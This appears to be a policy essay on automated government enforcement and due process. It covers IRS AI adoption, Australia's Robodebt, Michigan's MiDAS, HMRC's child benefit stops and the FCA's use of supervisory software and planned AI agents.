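The IRS workforce shrank by about a quarter between January and May 2025, from roughly 103,000 employees to 77,000, according to NYSSCPA's *TIGTA Flags Major IRS Management and Performance Challenges for 2026*. Taxgirl reports that the number of staff who audit returns and collect debts fell from 27,217 to 19,612 over the fiscal year, and to 17,517 by January 2026.

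Over the same period, the agency was adopting more AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts 126 active uses in June 2025, compared with the 10 that the IRS reported in August 2022. The 126 include tools that answer taxpayers' questions and help select organizations to audit, but 77 were still in development. The IRS's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, writes in the agency's data book that AI now identifies high-risk areas of fraud and non-compliance more accurately, but he gives no figures. GAO found that over a quarter of the entries in the IRS's inventory lacked an explanation of how the tool would benefit the agency.

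Revenue figures are weak evidence of whether AI has compensated for the missing staff. Revenue from audits fell 35% in 2025, to $6.5 billion, while revenue from the underreporter program was $3.9 billion, close to its 2023 level of $4 billion. Matching, the older and simpler technique, held up better, but audits can take years, so one year's revenue depends partly on earlier work. Kiplinger's *Fewer Agents, Fewer Audits* reports that the staff cuts appear to have increased the number of audits that end with no change, which suggests that the agency also became worse at choosing or carrying out audits.

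The IRS's Automated Collection System, which pursues debts the agency already knows about, collected $14.1 billion with 2,857 employees in 2025, compared with $12.7 billion with 4,828 the year before. TIGTA warns against reading this as a gain in productivity, because the IRS had restarted automated notices that it suspended during the pandemic, and it counted its employees at the end of the year, after many had left.

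Treasury officials also told Reuters that enforcement revenue rose 12% in the first five months of the 2026 fiscal year. But Reuters' *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows* notes that most enforcement revenue comes from unpaid balances. The increase is therefore weak evidence that the IRS has become better at finding hidden income. The article also reports that the IRS opened over 120,000 fewer audits in 2025 than in 2024.

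The cuts also affected the people who build and maintain the software. The IRS's research and analytics group told GAO that it had lost 63 employees who worked on AI at least part of the time. Particle News' *GAO finds IRS staff cuts jeopardize AI program* reports that half of the chief technology officer's AI team left in 2025, and that the office then paused support for 10 of its 11 AI projects. One official said that a model for selecting audits might have to stop, partly because the IRS was doing fewer audits and the model needed audit results as training data.

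## Wrong debts and fraud findings, and what due process requires

The IRS uses employers' reports to compare a year's wages with a year's tax return. Australia's welfare agency used the same kind of report to decide what people had earned in a particular fortnight, which the reports often didn't show. Its scheme, known as Robodebt, unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people (roughly A$4,000 each) between July 2015 and November 2019, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

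### How Robodebt invented income

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. Recipients report those earnings to Centrelink, the benefits service that the Department of Human Services ran at the time. Employers separately tell the tax office what they paid each worker, but the period covered can be as long as the financial year.

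The department had compared the two sets of figures for years. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), described the old method in an overview that the law blog barnoldlaw (2023) reproduces in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*. Each year, staff selected the roughly 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't explain the difference, asked the employer for details. The department would claim a debt only after these checks.

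Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three past years with as little staff time as possible. A letter told the recipient that the tax office had a different income figure and asked them to correct or confirm it online. If the recipient didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or agreed with the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period. If the income assigned to a fortnight was high enough to reduce the benefit, the software recorded an overpayment and the department demanded the money back, sometimes with a 10% penalty.

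Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits with no earnings. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year.

| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Was she on benefits? | No | Yes |
| What she told Centrelink she earned | No report needed | A$0 |
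| What averaging shows per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Apparent undeclared income | None | A$13,000 in total |

Her reports and her employer's report are both correct, but the software still calculates A$13,000 of undeclared income. It also understates her earnings in the first half of the year, but this doesn't help her, because she received no benefits then. Under a simplified benefit of A$500 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, a fortnightly income of A$1,000 would reduce her payment by A$450. Over 13 fortnights, she would owe A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the penalty, after receiving only A$6,500 in benefits. She could trigger this debt by logging in and truthfully confirming that she had earned A$26,000 that year.

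Averaging would have given the right answer if the employer had reported the exact dates of her job, or if she had earned the same amount all year. Few recipients with earnings had a stable income over the year, according to department data summarized on the website Austaxpolicy by Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar who wrote a report on averaging for the inquiry. The share was fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit. Among those whose income varied, more than 80% had periods when it differed from their average by over A$200 a fortnight. Deanna Amato, whose court case helped end the scheme, had worked full-time for six months of a financial year and then claimed a student benefit, much like the woman in the example.

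### Making recipients disprove the debt

Robodebt shifted the burden of proof from the department to the recipient, who had to find evidence that they didn't owe money, for jobs up to five years in the past. Centrelink had told recipients on its website to keep their payslips for six months. Some former employers had closed, and others wouldn't help.

Many people never knew they had to answer. The department sent letters to old postal addresses, or to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of recipients got in touch. The department nevertheless went ahead without a proper evaluation, and from September 2016 it sent 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files its staff had previously reviewed in a year. It deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would reply online. By late January 2017, 99,404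 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system, had a debt calculated by averaging.

The department took repayments out of current benefits, seized tax refunds and hired debt collectors. Some people first heard of their debt from a collector. The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 people. In objections sent to the Federal Court, recipients described severe hardship and suicidal thoughts. A mother told the court that her son had killed himself after a demand for money she says he didn't owe.

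Nobody knows what share of the debts were for the wrong amount. Some recipients had underreported their earnings, and in some cases payslips later confirmed a debt. But the court declared every debt based on averaging alone invalid, because an average couldn't show what a person earned in a given fortnight. An authority has no good basis for sending any of its demands if it can't tell which ones are correct.

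### Four years of warnings

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A paper to ministers in February 2015 said that the law would have to change. The proposal that reached Cabinet a few weeks later left out averaging and said that no legislation was needed.

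The Royal Commission found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently changed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that two of them, both senior officials, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal, and in 2017 the other had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct.

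Appeals didn't stop the scheme either. By the end of May 2017, the tribunal that heard welfare appeals had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions. The department corrected the debts in those cases and kept using the method on everyone else. It didn't challenge the decisions in a higher forum, where it might have received a binding ruling. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other recipients couldn't cite them. In 2019, when one recipient took her case to the Federal Court, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a judgment. The government gave up averaging that November, after its Solicitor-General advised that the method could not prove a debt.

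The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Instead, the government refunded what it had collected, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million under a settlement in 2021. Documents from the inquiry then supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been reckless about it. In September 2025, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland announced a further A$475 million in compensation in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*.

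The court approved that agreement in June 2026. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) puts the maximum cost at A$548.5 million, including legal and administrative expenses. About 125,000 people have registered, according to *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (Garbutt-Young). They can choose either a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or an individual assessment of their losses. Services Australia, the agency that now runs Centrelink, says in *New robodebt class action settlement* that it expects payments for individual assessments to start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

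Reuters' *Australia agrees to record $309m payout to victims of illegal debt recovery* (2025) puts total repayment and compensation at A$2.4 billion. That figure seems to include about A$1 billion in debts that the government cancelled before anyone had paid them. Without those debts, the total is about A$1.4 billion, not counting the cost of running the scheme and undoing it.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

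Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with averages, and its software also accused people of fraud. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and that the state's auditor had found it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. The agency hired contractors to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which would check claims and detect fraud.

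From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS could flag a claim, find it fraudulent and impose a penalty without any official considering the case. State law allowed a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, so a $2,000 overpayment could become a $10,000 debt. The agency's collectors took people's wages and tax refunds, and some people lost their homes or went bankrupt.

The state later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made on its own and overturned 20,965 of them, an error rate of 93% (Associated Press, 2017). According to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017), a larger review that ended in August 2017 covered 62,784 cases in which the accused had never appealed, and reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had resolved.

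These are shares of the accusations that were wrong, so in the first group MiDAS's precision was about 7%. They don't measure what share of honest claimants MiDAS accused, or how much fraud it missed. A reversal also doesn't always mean the claimant was innocent, because the agency reversed some findings when it could no longer get the evidence. These results are still terrible for fraud findings, which normally require proof that a person lied on purpose.

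Staff helped decide a second group of cases that MiDAS had flagged. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that reviewers had checked 14,454 of these cases and overturned 47.5%. In explaining the reversals, the agency said it had averaged wages over a whole quarter in 72% of them. A carpenter who earned $6,500 in six weeks and then claimed benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter would appear to have earned $500 every week, including those when he truthfully reported no work.

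The staff-assisted cases went wrong about half as often as the automatic ones, but the cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure what the staff contributed. The reasons for the reversals show a limit on how much staff could help. An official who applies a bad averaging rule by hand reaches the same wrong answer as the software, and only 13% of the cases reviewed were reversed for reasons unrelated to averaging.

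Michigan stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015. A state audit the next year found that the state's unemployment agency still needed to give people a better explanation of why it was accusing them (FOX 17, *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings*, 2016).

The accused then spent years establishing that they could sue for damages. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three for claimants who argued that the agency had violated their right to due process under the state constitution. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) explains that the court allowed damages for such violations for the first time, where state law offers no other remedy. MiDAS had wrongly accused around 40,000 people. Carr reports that about 3,000 people shared a $20 million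 settlement in January 2024, nearly nine years after the case began, and received about $6,700 each on average.

### Britain's missing return journeys

In 2025, the British tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families because Home Office data had no record of the claimant returning from a trip abroad. Parents generally lose the benefit if they leave the country for more than eight weeks. HMRC stopped the payments before writing to ask for evidence that the claimants still lived in the UK.

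The data often didn't record families' return journeys. A family could fly out of Belfast, return through Dublin and drive across a border with no routine passport checks. Some families had booked flights they never took. HMRC's own reviews later found that more than half of the families, at least 12,000, still qualified.

HMRC already had data that could have prevented many of these errors. Employers report wages to it every payday, and a parent still on a British payroll has probably not emigrated. HMRC had checked payroll records in a trial of the scheme but dropped that check when the scheme expanded. After the press and members of parliament took up the cases in the autumn of 2025, HMRC apologized, brought back the payroll check and promised to give families a month to reply before stopping their payments.

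HMRC changed course within months, while Australia took about three years from the first public outcry. HMRC's mistake was also easier to demonstrate, because a parent still living in Belfast had plainly not emigrated, whereas a Robodebt recipient first had to work out how the software had calculated the debt.

### Errors of data, rule, procedure and incentive

All three schemes produced wrong results on a large scale, but for different reasons.

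| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Child benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Yearly totals, mostly correct | Quarterly totals, with no weekly detail | Many return journeys missing |
| Rule | Spread pay evenly over the period | Spread pay evenly over the quarter | No recorded return means the family has left |
| Procedure | Recipient must disprove the debt | Software finds fraud and sets the penalty | Stop the payment, then ask |
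| Incentive | A$1.7 billion in promised savings | Large debts and pressure to recover overpayments | £350 million in expected savings |

An agency that misidentifies the kind of error will probably fix the wrong thing. Cleaner data would have helped British parents, but more accurate yearly totals would not have helped Robodebt recipients, whose totals were usually right. Most of the Australian errors would have been prevented by a better rule. If the agencies had asked people before acting against them, they would have caught many errors of both kinds before anyone was hurt, and a question harms a family much less than a stopped payment.

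Incentives explain why officials tolerated the other errors for so long. The Australian department had promised savings that depended on keeping staff out of the process, so every call from a confused recipient reduced those savings. An agency in that position may treat a high number of debts as success. An AI regulator could do the same if it funds itself from fines, or if it reports how many violations it found but not how many it later withdrew.

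Random checks could have exposed the worst of this in a few days, the time it takes to check ten files. If 93% of MiDAS's automatic findings were wrong, an official who properly examined ten at random would have found about nine errors on average. The agency instead let the software make findings for almost two years.

### What an accused person is owed

Due process is the set of protections that an authority owes people before or after it acts against them. These protections differ between legal systems, but they usually include notice of the accusation, reasons, a chance to answer, a decision-maker who can change the result, and an appeal.

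Notice has to reach the person. Australia's Robodebt scheme treated an unanswered letter as an admission, although most recipients in its trials had not responded. The hypothetical audit tool described earlier wrongly flags 4,900 of 98,000 compliant firms. If 60% of those 4,900 don't reply, as in the Robodebt trials, an authority that treats silence as an admission will penalize 2,940 compliant firms.

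Reasons have to be specific enough for the person to spot the mistake. Robodebt notices stated an amount but didn't explain how the department had calculated it. A sentence such as "we have assumed that you earned A$1,000 in the fortnight starting 2 March" would have let the woman in the example answer at once that she was out of work. For a hiring chatbot, useful reasons would include the test applications, the scores the chatbot gave them, and the rule the authority believes the results violate. The Royal Commission recommended that agencies explain in plain language how they automate decisions, and that they release the underlying rules so independent experts can examine them.

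The timing of the hearing matters most to people who can't wait for the money. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the state must hold a hearing before it ends a person's welfare payments, because a person wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on while the case is decided. Six years later, in Mathews v. Eldridge, the court declined to extend this rule to disability benefits and set out the test that American courts still use. A court weighs three factors:

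- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong result, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk
- the government's interest, including the cost and delay of the safeguard

George Eldridge had received a questionnaire, the agency's provisional reasons and a chance to respond in writing before his payments stopped. The court thought this was enough because disability benefits weren't based on financial need, the decisions rested mainly on doctors' reports, and a claimant who won a later hearing would receive back pay. A dissenting judge pointed out that the bank had foreclosed on Eldridge's home in the meantime.

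To apply the test roughly, suppose a wrongful suspension costs a small firm €10,000, and ten hours of review beforehand costs the authority €300 and catches every mistake. In the earlier example, 72% of flags were wrong, so reviewing each flag before acting on it would avoid an average loss of €7,200. The review is worth its cost if more than 3% of flags are wrong. This calculation leaves out the harm that guilty firms do during the review, which might justify acting first when a product is dangerous. It also leaves out harms that are hard to price, such as the shame many Robodebt recipients felt when the government treated them as cheats.

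MiDAS does badly on the due process test. Its victims had already lost their jobs, almost all of its automatic findings were wrong, and a basic check by a trained official would have cost little by comparison. In Cahoo v. SAS Analytics (2019), a federal appeals court let claimants pursue a due process case against officials involved with the system.

Law professor Danielle Citron anticipated much of this in "Technological Due Process" (2008). She argued that the Mathews test undervalues safeguards against software errors when courts apply it one person at a time. Hiring an expert to examine the code could correct thousands of decisions, because the same fault may affect everyone in the system, but it looks far too expensive when weighed against one claimant's benefits. For Robodebt, one A$100,000 study of averaging would have cost about 23 cents for each of the 433,000 people affected.

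Citron also argued that programmers can unintentionally change the law when they translate it into code. In Colorado, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. Legislatures debate new rules and agencies usually have to publish theirs, but people outside the project may never see a rule that exists only in software. She proposed that systems record the rules behind each decision, that agencies test the systems publicly, and that officials who rely on a computer's finding explain why. She thought agencies should avoid automating decisions that call for discretion. Deciding whether a hiring firm has a lawful reason for a gap in scores calls for discretion, while checking whether the firm has published its audit is much closer to applying a fixed rule.

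### When a human is in the loop

European law deals with automated decisions more directly. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorizes automated decisions must include its own suitable safeguards.

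An agency could get around the word "solely" by having an official click "approve" on every result. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, when it held in the SCHUFA case that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. But Article 22 protects only individuals. It could help a self-employed developer whom an authority penalized automatically, but not the five-person company that sells the hiring chatbot. EU product law does give companies a separate right to be heard.

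Michigan's staff-assisted cases suggest that a nominal human check may achieve little. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a report for a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures, calls the usual "human in the loop" unsatisfactory because human review of automated decisions isn't always meaningful. An official needs enough time to examine a case, access to evidence that the software didn't use, and permission to disagree with it. If an official has to clear 100 flags in an eight-hour day, each gets less than five minutes, which is probably too little to discover that a worker was unemployed for half the year.

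Permission to disagree must also cover the rule itself. Tribunal members repeatedly reversed Robodebt decisions, but the software kept averaging income. An authority could require itself to search for other cases with the same fault after a successful appeal, and to stop issuing penalties under a disputed rule until somebody has settled whether the rule is lawful. The Royal Commission made similar but narrower recommendations. It wanted the tribunal to publish important welfare decisions, the agency to bring significant ones to senior officials' attention, and debt collection to stop during a dispute unless the law expressly authorized it to continue.

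Karanicolas is also sceptical of relying on risk assessments, which the EU's AI Act and many government policies use to decide how closely to control a system. He argues that they handle predictable, measurable harms better than harms to individuals or unexpected harms. He wants agencies to define clear performance standards and plan for withdrawing systems that fail. For example, an agency could commit to suspending a tool if more than 5% of a random sample of its findings are wrong. This limit would be easier to enforce if the agency set it before knowing how much money the tool saves.

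### Whether small firms need as much protection

A company has weaker claims to some of these protections than a person on benefits. It chose to sell a product in a regulated market, and a wrongful fine doesn't usually leave anyone hungry. Asking it for documents is also fairer if the law required it in advance to keep them, whereas Australians were asked for old payslips they had thrown away on their government's advice. Large companies can pay lawyers and treat an occasional mistaken penalty as a cost of doing business.

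Delay can also hurt people outside the dispute. If the hiring chatbot unlawfully marks down women, it may reject more of them each week the hearings last. American courts have long accepted this argument for dangerous goods. In North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago (1908), the Supreme Court allowed the city to seize and destroy food without a prior hearing if the city considered the food rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards.

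But a lawsuit afterwards helps only a company that stays in business long enough to bring it. Suppose the five-person firm has sales of €50,000 a month, costs of €45,000 and €60,000 in the bank. If an authority suspends its only product, the firm runs out of money in about 40 days. An appeal that takes three months may clear the firm after it has closed. A company with 20 products that sell equally well would lose 5% of its sales if one were suspended, and could wait years for a decision.

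One reason the court in Mathews did not require a hearing before benefits stopped was that a claimant who wins a later appeal can receive back pay for every missed payment. A small firm that wins an appeal seldom recovers the customers who moved to a competitor during its suspension, and the authority may not have to compensate it. A hearing before the penalty is therefore more important for some businesses than it was for Eldridge, even though their owners are less likely to be poor.

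Small firms may also fail to contest wrong penalties. If a lawyer charges €5,000 and the fine is €2,000, an innocent firm saves money by paying the fine. The authority could then cite the low rate of appeals as evidence that its software works well, even if many of its penalties are wrong. Michigan's final review covered 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed, and nearly 70% of them were wrong.

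The Supreme Court considered a similar problem involving a small business in Barry v. Barchi (1979). New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after his horse tested positive for a drug. The court accepted that the state could suspend him before a full hearing, given the test result and the public interest in honest races. It still ruled for the trainer, because the law didn't guarantee him a prompt hearing after the suspension began, and he could have served the whole penalty before anyone heard his case.

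An authority that oversees AI firms could adopt a similar approach. It could let software send reminders and requests for documents, since a mistaken one takes an hour or two to deal with, but require an official to hear from a firm before suspending its product. In an emergency, it could suspend the product first and decide within days. It could also suspend only the part of the product that causes concern. The hiring firm, for example, could stop scoring applicants for two weeks while its chatbot kept collecting their answers, which would protect applicants and still leave the firm with a product to sell.

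## Britain's financial regulator: software that scans many firms

The welfare agencies in Australia and Michigan let software determine what people owed. Financial supervisors more often use it to choose which firms their staff should examine. Such software is usually called SupTech, short for supervisory technology. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is a good test case for SupTech because it oversees thousands of small businesses, such as mortgage brokers, financial advisers and car dealers that arrange loans.

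The FCA regulates the conduct of roughly 35,500 firms, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026). It had 5,510 employees in March 2026, 131 more than a year earlier, according to Insurance Age's *FCA headcount rises to 5,510*. Of these, 1,811 worked in supervision, policy and competition, so even if they all only supervised, each would have about 20 firms. Staff cost £539.7 million, or about £15,000 per regulated firm, which the industry funds through fees. At that rate, an authority overseeing 100,000 AI deployers would spend £1.5 billion a year on staff.

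The FCA will probably have to spread its staff across more firms. EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026) reports that about 60,000 legal, accountancy and company-service businesses should come under its anti-money-laundering supervision between late 2028 and 2030, if Parliament passes the necessary law. PYMNTS argues that the FCA can't cover the increase with staff alone and will need software to read filings and direct investigators to the worst offenders.

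### From a new website to a public warning

A new website that offers British savers 12% a year on a crypto investment may be breaking two rules. A business generally needs permission from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to sell regulated financial products in the UK. Without permission, it usually needs an authorised firm to approve its advertisements, which the FCA calls financial promotions. But the FCA first has to find the website among the thousands that people create every day.

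The FCA's *Financial promotions data 2024* (2025) shows how many websites reached each stage of that search.

| Stage in 2024 | Number | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| New websites that the FCA identified and assessed with the help of software | About 480,000 | |
| Websites and social media platforms that it then reviewed | Just over 3,700 | 0.8% |
| Public warnings | Over 1,600 | 43% |

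The FCA doesn't explain in these data how its software scores a website. A simple program could search the text for investment terms, check for prices in pounds, and look the company up in the FCA's public register of authorised firms. It would also have to compare web addresses and phone numbers, because some scammers copy the name of a real firm. *FCA's Q3 Report Reveals 5,310 Amended Financial Promotions amid Regulatory Scrutiny* (Kirui, 2023) reports that these "clones" accounted for 11% of the FCA's warnings in one quarter.

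The register makes this search much easier than looking for missing bias audits in New York. A company that sells investments to the British public and isn't on the register has probably broken the law, whereas an employer with no published audit may have had no duty to publish one. Few AI laws require a firm to get a licence before it sells a product, so an AI regulator that copied the FCA's software would usually have no list of lawful sellers to check websites against.

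If each warning came from a single review, 43% of the FCA's reviews ended in a warning. In the hypothetical example of 100,000 deployers, 28% of the flags were correct. The FCA's precision may be higher than 43%, since one warning can cover several websites and some illegal sites may have disappeared before anyone finished reviewing them.

The false negative rate is a bigger unknown. About 476,000 websites went no further than the first assessment. If one in 200 of them was illegal, the software missed about 2,400, more than the number of warnings it helped produce. The FCA could check this by having officials read a random sample of 2,000 rejected sites. If they found nothing illegal, the FCA could be fairly confident that the software had missed no more than about 700. At 15 minutes per site, this would take one official three months.

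### Getting an advertisement changed or removed

What the FCA can do about a bad advertisement depends mainly on whether the firm behind it is authorised. An authorised firm usually changes or withdraws the advertisement when the FCA objects, because it can't trade without the FCA's permission. In 2024, authorised firms changed or withdrew 19,766 promotions. That year the FCA restricted the advertising of only 20 firms, 18 of which agreed to the restriction. Each corrected advertisement therefore costs the FCA very little, but an AI regulator that doesn't license firms could not count on the same cooperation.

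The FCA cannot withdraw permission from the seller of the crypto investment, who has none and may be abroad. It can publish a warning, ask a platform to remove the material, or prosecute. A warning does not take the website down, and the FCA complains that X and Discord have refused to remove unlawful content except in exceptional circumstances. In June 2025 it joined eight other regulators in a week of action against "finfluencers", people who promote financial products on social media. The FCA reports 650 takedown requests, 50 warnings and three arrests from that week.

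The FCA also makes authorised firms responsible for some unauthorised ones. Since February 2024, a firm has needed special permission to approve promotions for unauthorised businesses outside its own group. It must monitor the promotions it approves, and it must tell the FCA when it approves, changes or withdraws one for certain high-risk products. The FCA can take away this permission, which gives the approver a reason to do the work properly. One approver installed software that detects changes to its clients' websites, so it can investigate if a client edits an advertisement after approval. An AI audit goes out of date in the same way when a deployer changes its system after the audit.

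### Why the number of withdrawn advertisements rose so fast

Firms changed or withdrew fewer than 600 promotions in 2021 and almost 20,000 in 2024, according to Finance Magnates. The FCA adopted much more software over those years, but the increase in changed or withdrawn promotions is a poor measure of what the software achieved.

One firm accounts for a large part of the increase. According to the legal news service FIN, it withdrew 6,792 promotions in the third quarter of 2024, many of them old advertisements it removed as a precaution. Without that firm, the 2024 total would have been 12,974, an increase of 30% from 2023 rather than the official 97.5%.

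The count also includes many advertisements that the FCA never reviewed. Financial Planning Today's *FCA financial promotions interventions double* reports that in one quarter the FCA reviewed 943 promotions, while firms changed or withdrew 3,273. A firm that learns of a fault in one advertisement may remove every other one with the same fault. In 2024, 46 claims management companies, which pursue compensation for customers for a fee, changed or withdrew 9,197 promotions, an average of 200 each. That may be good for consumers, but one letter to a large advertiser can raise the total more than months of scanning small ones. The law firm Linklaters suspected that the FCA was getting mass withdrawals in this way. Linklaters also found that websites and social media made up a falling share of the promotions that firms changed or withdrew.

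The FCA found 69% of the 943 promotions through its own monitoring and relied on consumers, firms and other regulators to report most of the rest. Staff probably found some of that 69% without software.

The FCA also began regulating crypto promotions in October 2023, which gave it a large new group of advertisers to police. Of the 2,329 warnings it issued in 2025, 1,528 concerned unauthorised crypto businesses and promotions, according to its *Information on crypto-related alerts* (2026). The FCA cancelled the authorisations of over 1,500 firms in 2024, more than triple the number in 2021. Better data is only part of the reason, because Parliament gave the FCA a faster way to cancel unused permissions in 2021.

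The total number of warnings hardly changed. The FCA issued 2,286 in 2023, 2,240 in 2024 and 2,329 in 2025. Its website scanning led to over 1,600 of the 2024 warnings, about 71%, yet the total was slightly lower than the year before. Scanning may have found firms that the FCA would otherwise have learned about from the public, or may already have led to many of the warnings in 2023. The FCA may also have had only enough staff to issue about 2,300 warnings a year, however many sites the software found.

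Formal enforcement is rarer still. Linklaters counts 47 enforcement outcomes in the year to March 2026, up from 42. Criminal convictions rose from 5 to 17, but the number of fines on firms fell from 16 to 7.

### Whether consumers lose less money

These are all counts of FCA actions. Warnings can increase because the software improved or because there are more scams, and the counts alone don't show which.

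The FCA estimates that its work in 2025/26 delivered £5.6 billion in benefits. According to its *Annual report and accounts 2025/26* (2026), this figure comes from the cost-benefit analyses published with new rules over the past ten years, which estimate what each rule would achieve. It therefore has almost nothing to do with scanning. The FCA also cautions in the report that changes in its performance measures may reflect existing trends or outside events.

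Firm Checker, a tool that tells consumers whether a firm is authorised, provides slightly better evidence. People have used it an estimated 1.9 million times since January 2025. The FCA says that after an advertising campaign in early 2026, its firm warnings helped protect an average of 694 consumers a week, an increase of 49%. These people were at least looking for information about a firm when they saw the warning. Some would have kept their money without the warning, and others may have found another scam.

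National fraud figures are too broad to show whether the FCA's scanning works. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, the FCA's chief executive, Rathi (2026), cited an industry estimate that Britain lost almost £1.3 billion to payment fraud in the previous year. Much of that fraud doesn't involve the investment advertisements that the FCA scans for, so losses could rise even if the scanning worked well.

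A randomized trial would give a clearer answer. When the FCA has more suspicious websites than its staff can review in a week, it could choose at random which to review first. It could then compare the losses victims report from websites it dealt with early and late. The average wait would be no longer than it is now, although the FCA should probably exempt the most dangerous sites from the trial.

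### The agents the FCA is considering

In July 2026 the FCA reported that AI automation had cut the time needed for simpler cases from up to four hours to about six minutes on average. This exaggerates the saving because it compares the longest time under the old method with the average under the new one. If the old average was one hour, for example, the saving is 90%, not the 97.5% calculated from four hours. That would still be large, but the announcement gives neither the number of cases nor the share that the software got wrong.

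The FCA is also adding AI to parts of its authorisation process so that staff can clear routine applications faster and spend more time on risky ones. Its most ambitious plans involve AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks and choose each step as they go. Rathi said in June 2026 that the FCA was exploring agents as a "first responder" in wholesale markets, where banks and funds trade with each other. The FCA receives a billion rows of data a day. An agent might detect that somebody bought shares an hour before a takeover announcement, collect that person's earlier trades, and write a summary for a supervisor. Rathi described the work as exploratory, but the annual report, published about two weeks later, mentions "deploying" such a tool, so it is unclear how far the work had progressed.

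In October the FCA said it planned to become an "agentic regulator", according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*. It wants to automate more supervisory work and intervene sooner when it finds a problem. Rathi's draft speech for a City of London dinner on 22 October gave more detail. According to EconoTimes, it said agents could review cases, combine firms' regulatory returns with intelligence from elsewhere, and flag gaps or worrying details to staff. Human specialists would still judge possible market manipulation by AI and risks to the wider financial system. The draft gave no timetable.

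The collapse of London Capital & Finance in 2019 shows why combining information could be valuable. The authorised firm had sold high-risk bonds to more than 11,000 people and owed them about £237 million when it failed. A financial adviser had written to the FCA about the firm in 2015, and members of the public had phoned with concerns. An independent investigation by Elizabeth Gloster, a former judge, found that the FCA had failed to put the warnings together and consider the business as a whole. An agent that could read letters, call records and accounts might have connected the warnings. But some FCA staff had reassured callers because the firm was authorised, and an agent with only a brief note of such a call could also have missed the concern.

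Leaving decisions with staff also gives less protection than it seems to if the agent chooses what they read. An official who receives a two-page summary of a mortgage broker's file is unlikely to ask about a letter the summary left out. The FCA could have a second official read a sample of complete files without the summary, then check whether both officials reach the same decision.

Rathi's views on rules may make the software's work harder. Lyon (2026), in *Threats to financial system 'on steroids' after AI boom, FCA chief warns*, reports that he criticized "tick-box" rulemaking in the October speech and wanted regulation to focus more on results. His argument is good, since new products can spread long before Parliament acts. "Buy now, pay later" credit took about six years to come under full FCA regulation. In the meantime, the FCA used its existing powers. In 2024, for example, four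 firms offering this credit changed or withdrew 856 promotions after the FCA intervened.

However, software can check a tick-box rule more reliably than a broad standard. A program can easily check whether an advertisement contains the required risk warning, but judging whether the whole advertisement is "clear, fair and not misleading", as the FCA requires, is harder. Language models can attempt that judgement, but reasonable people disagree about many of the answers, so the FCA would find it harder to measure the model's error rate. A small firm would also find it harder to predict what the model would flag.

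### What has gone wrong with SupTech elsewhere

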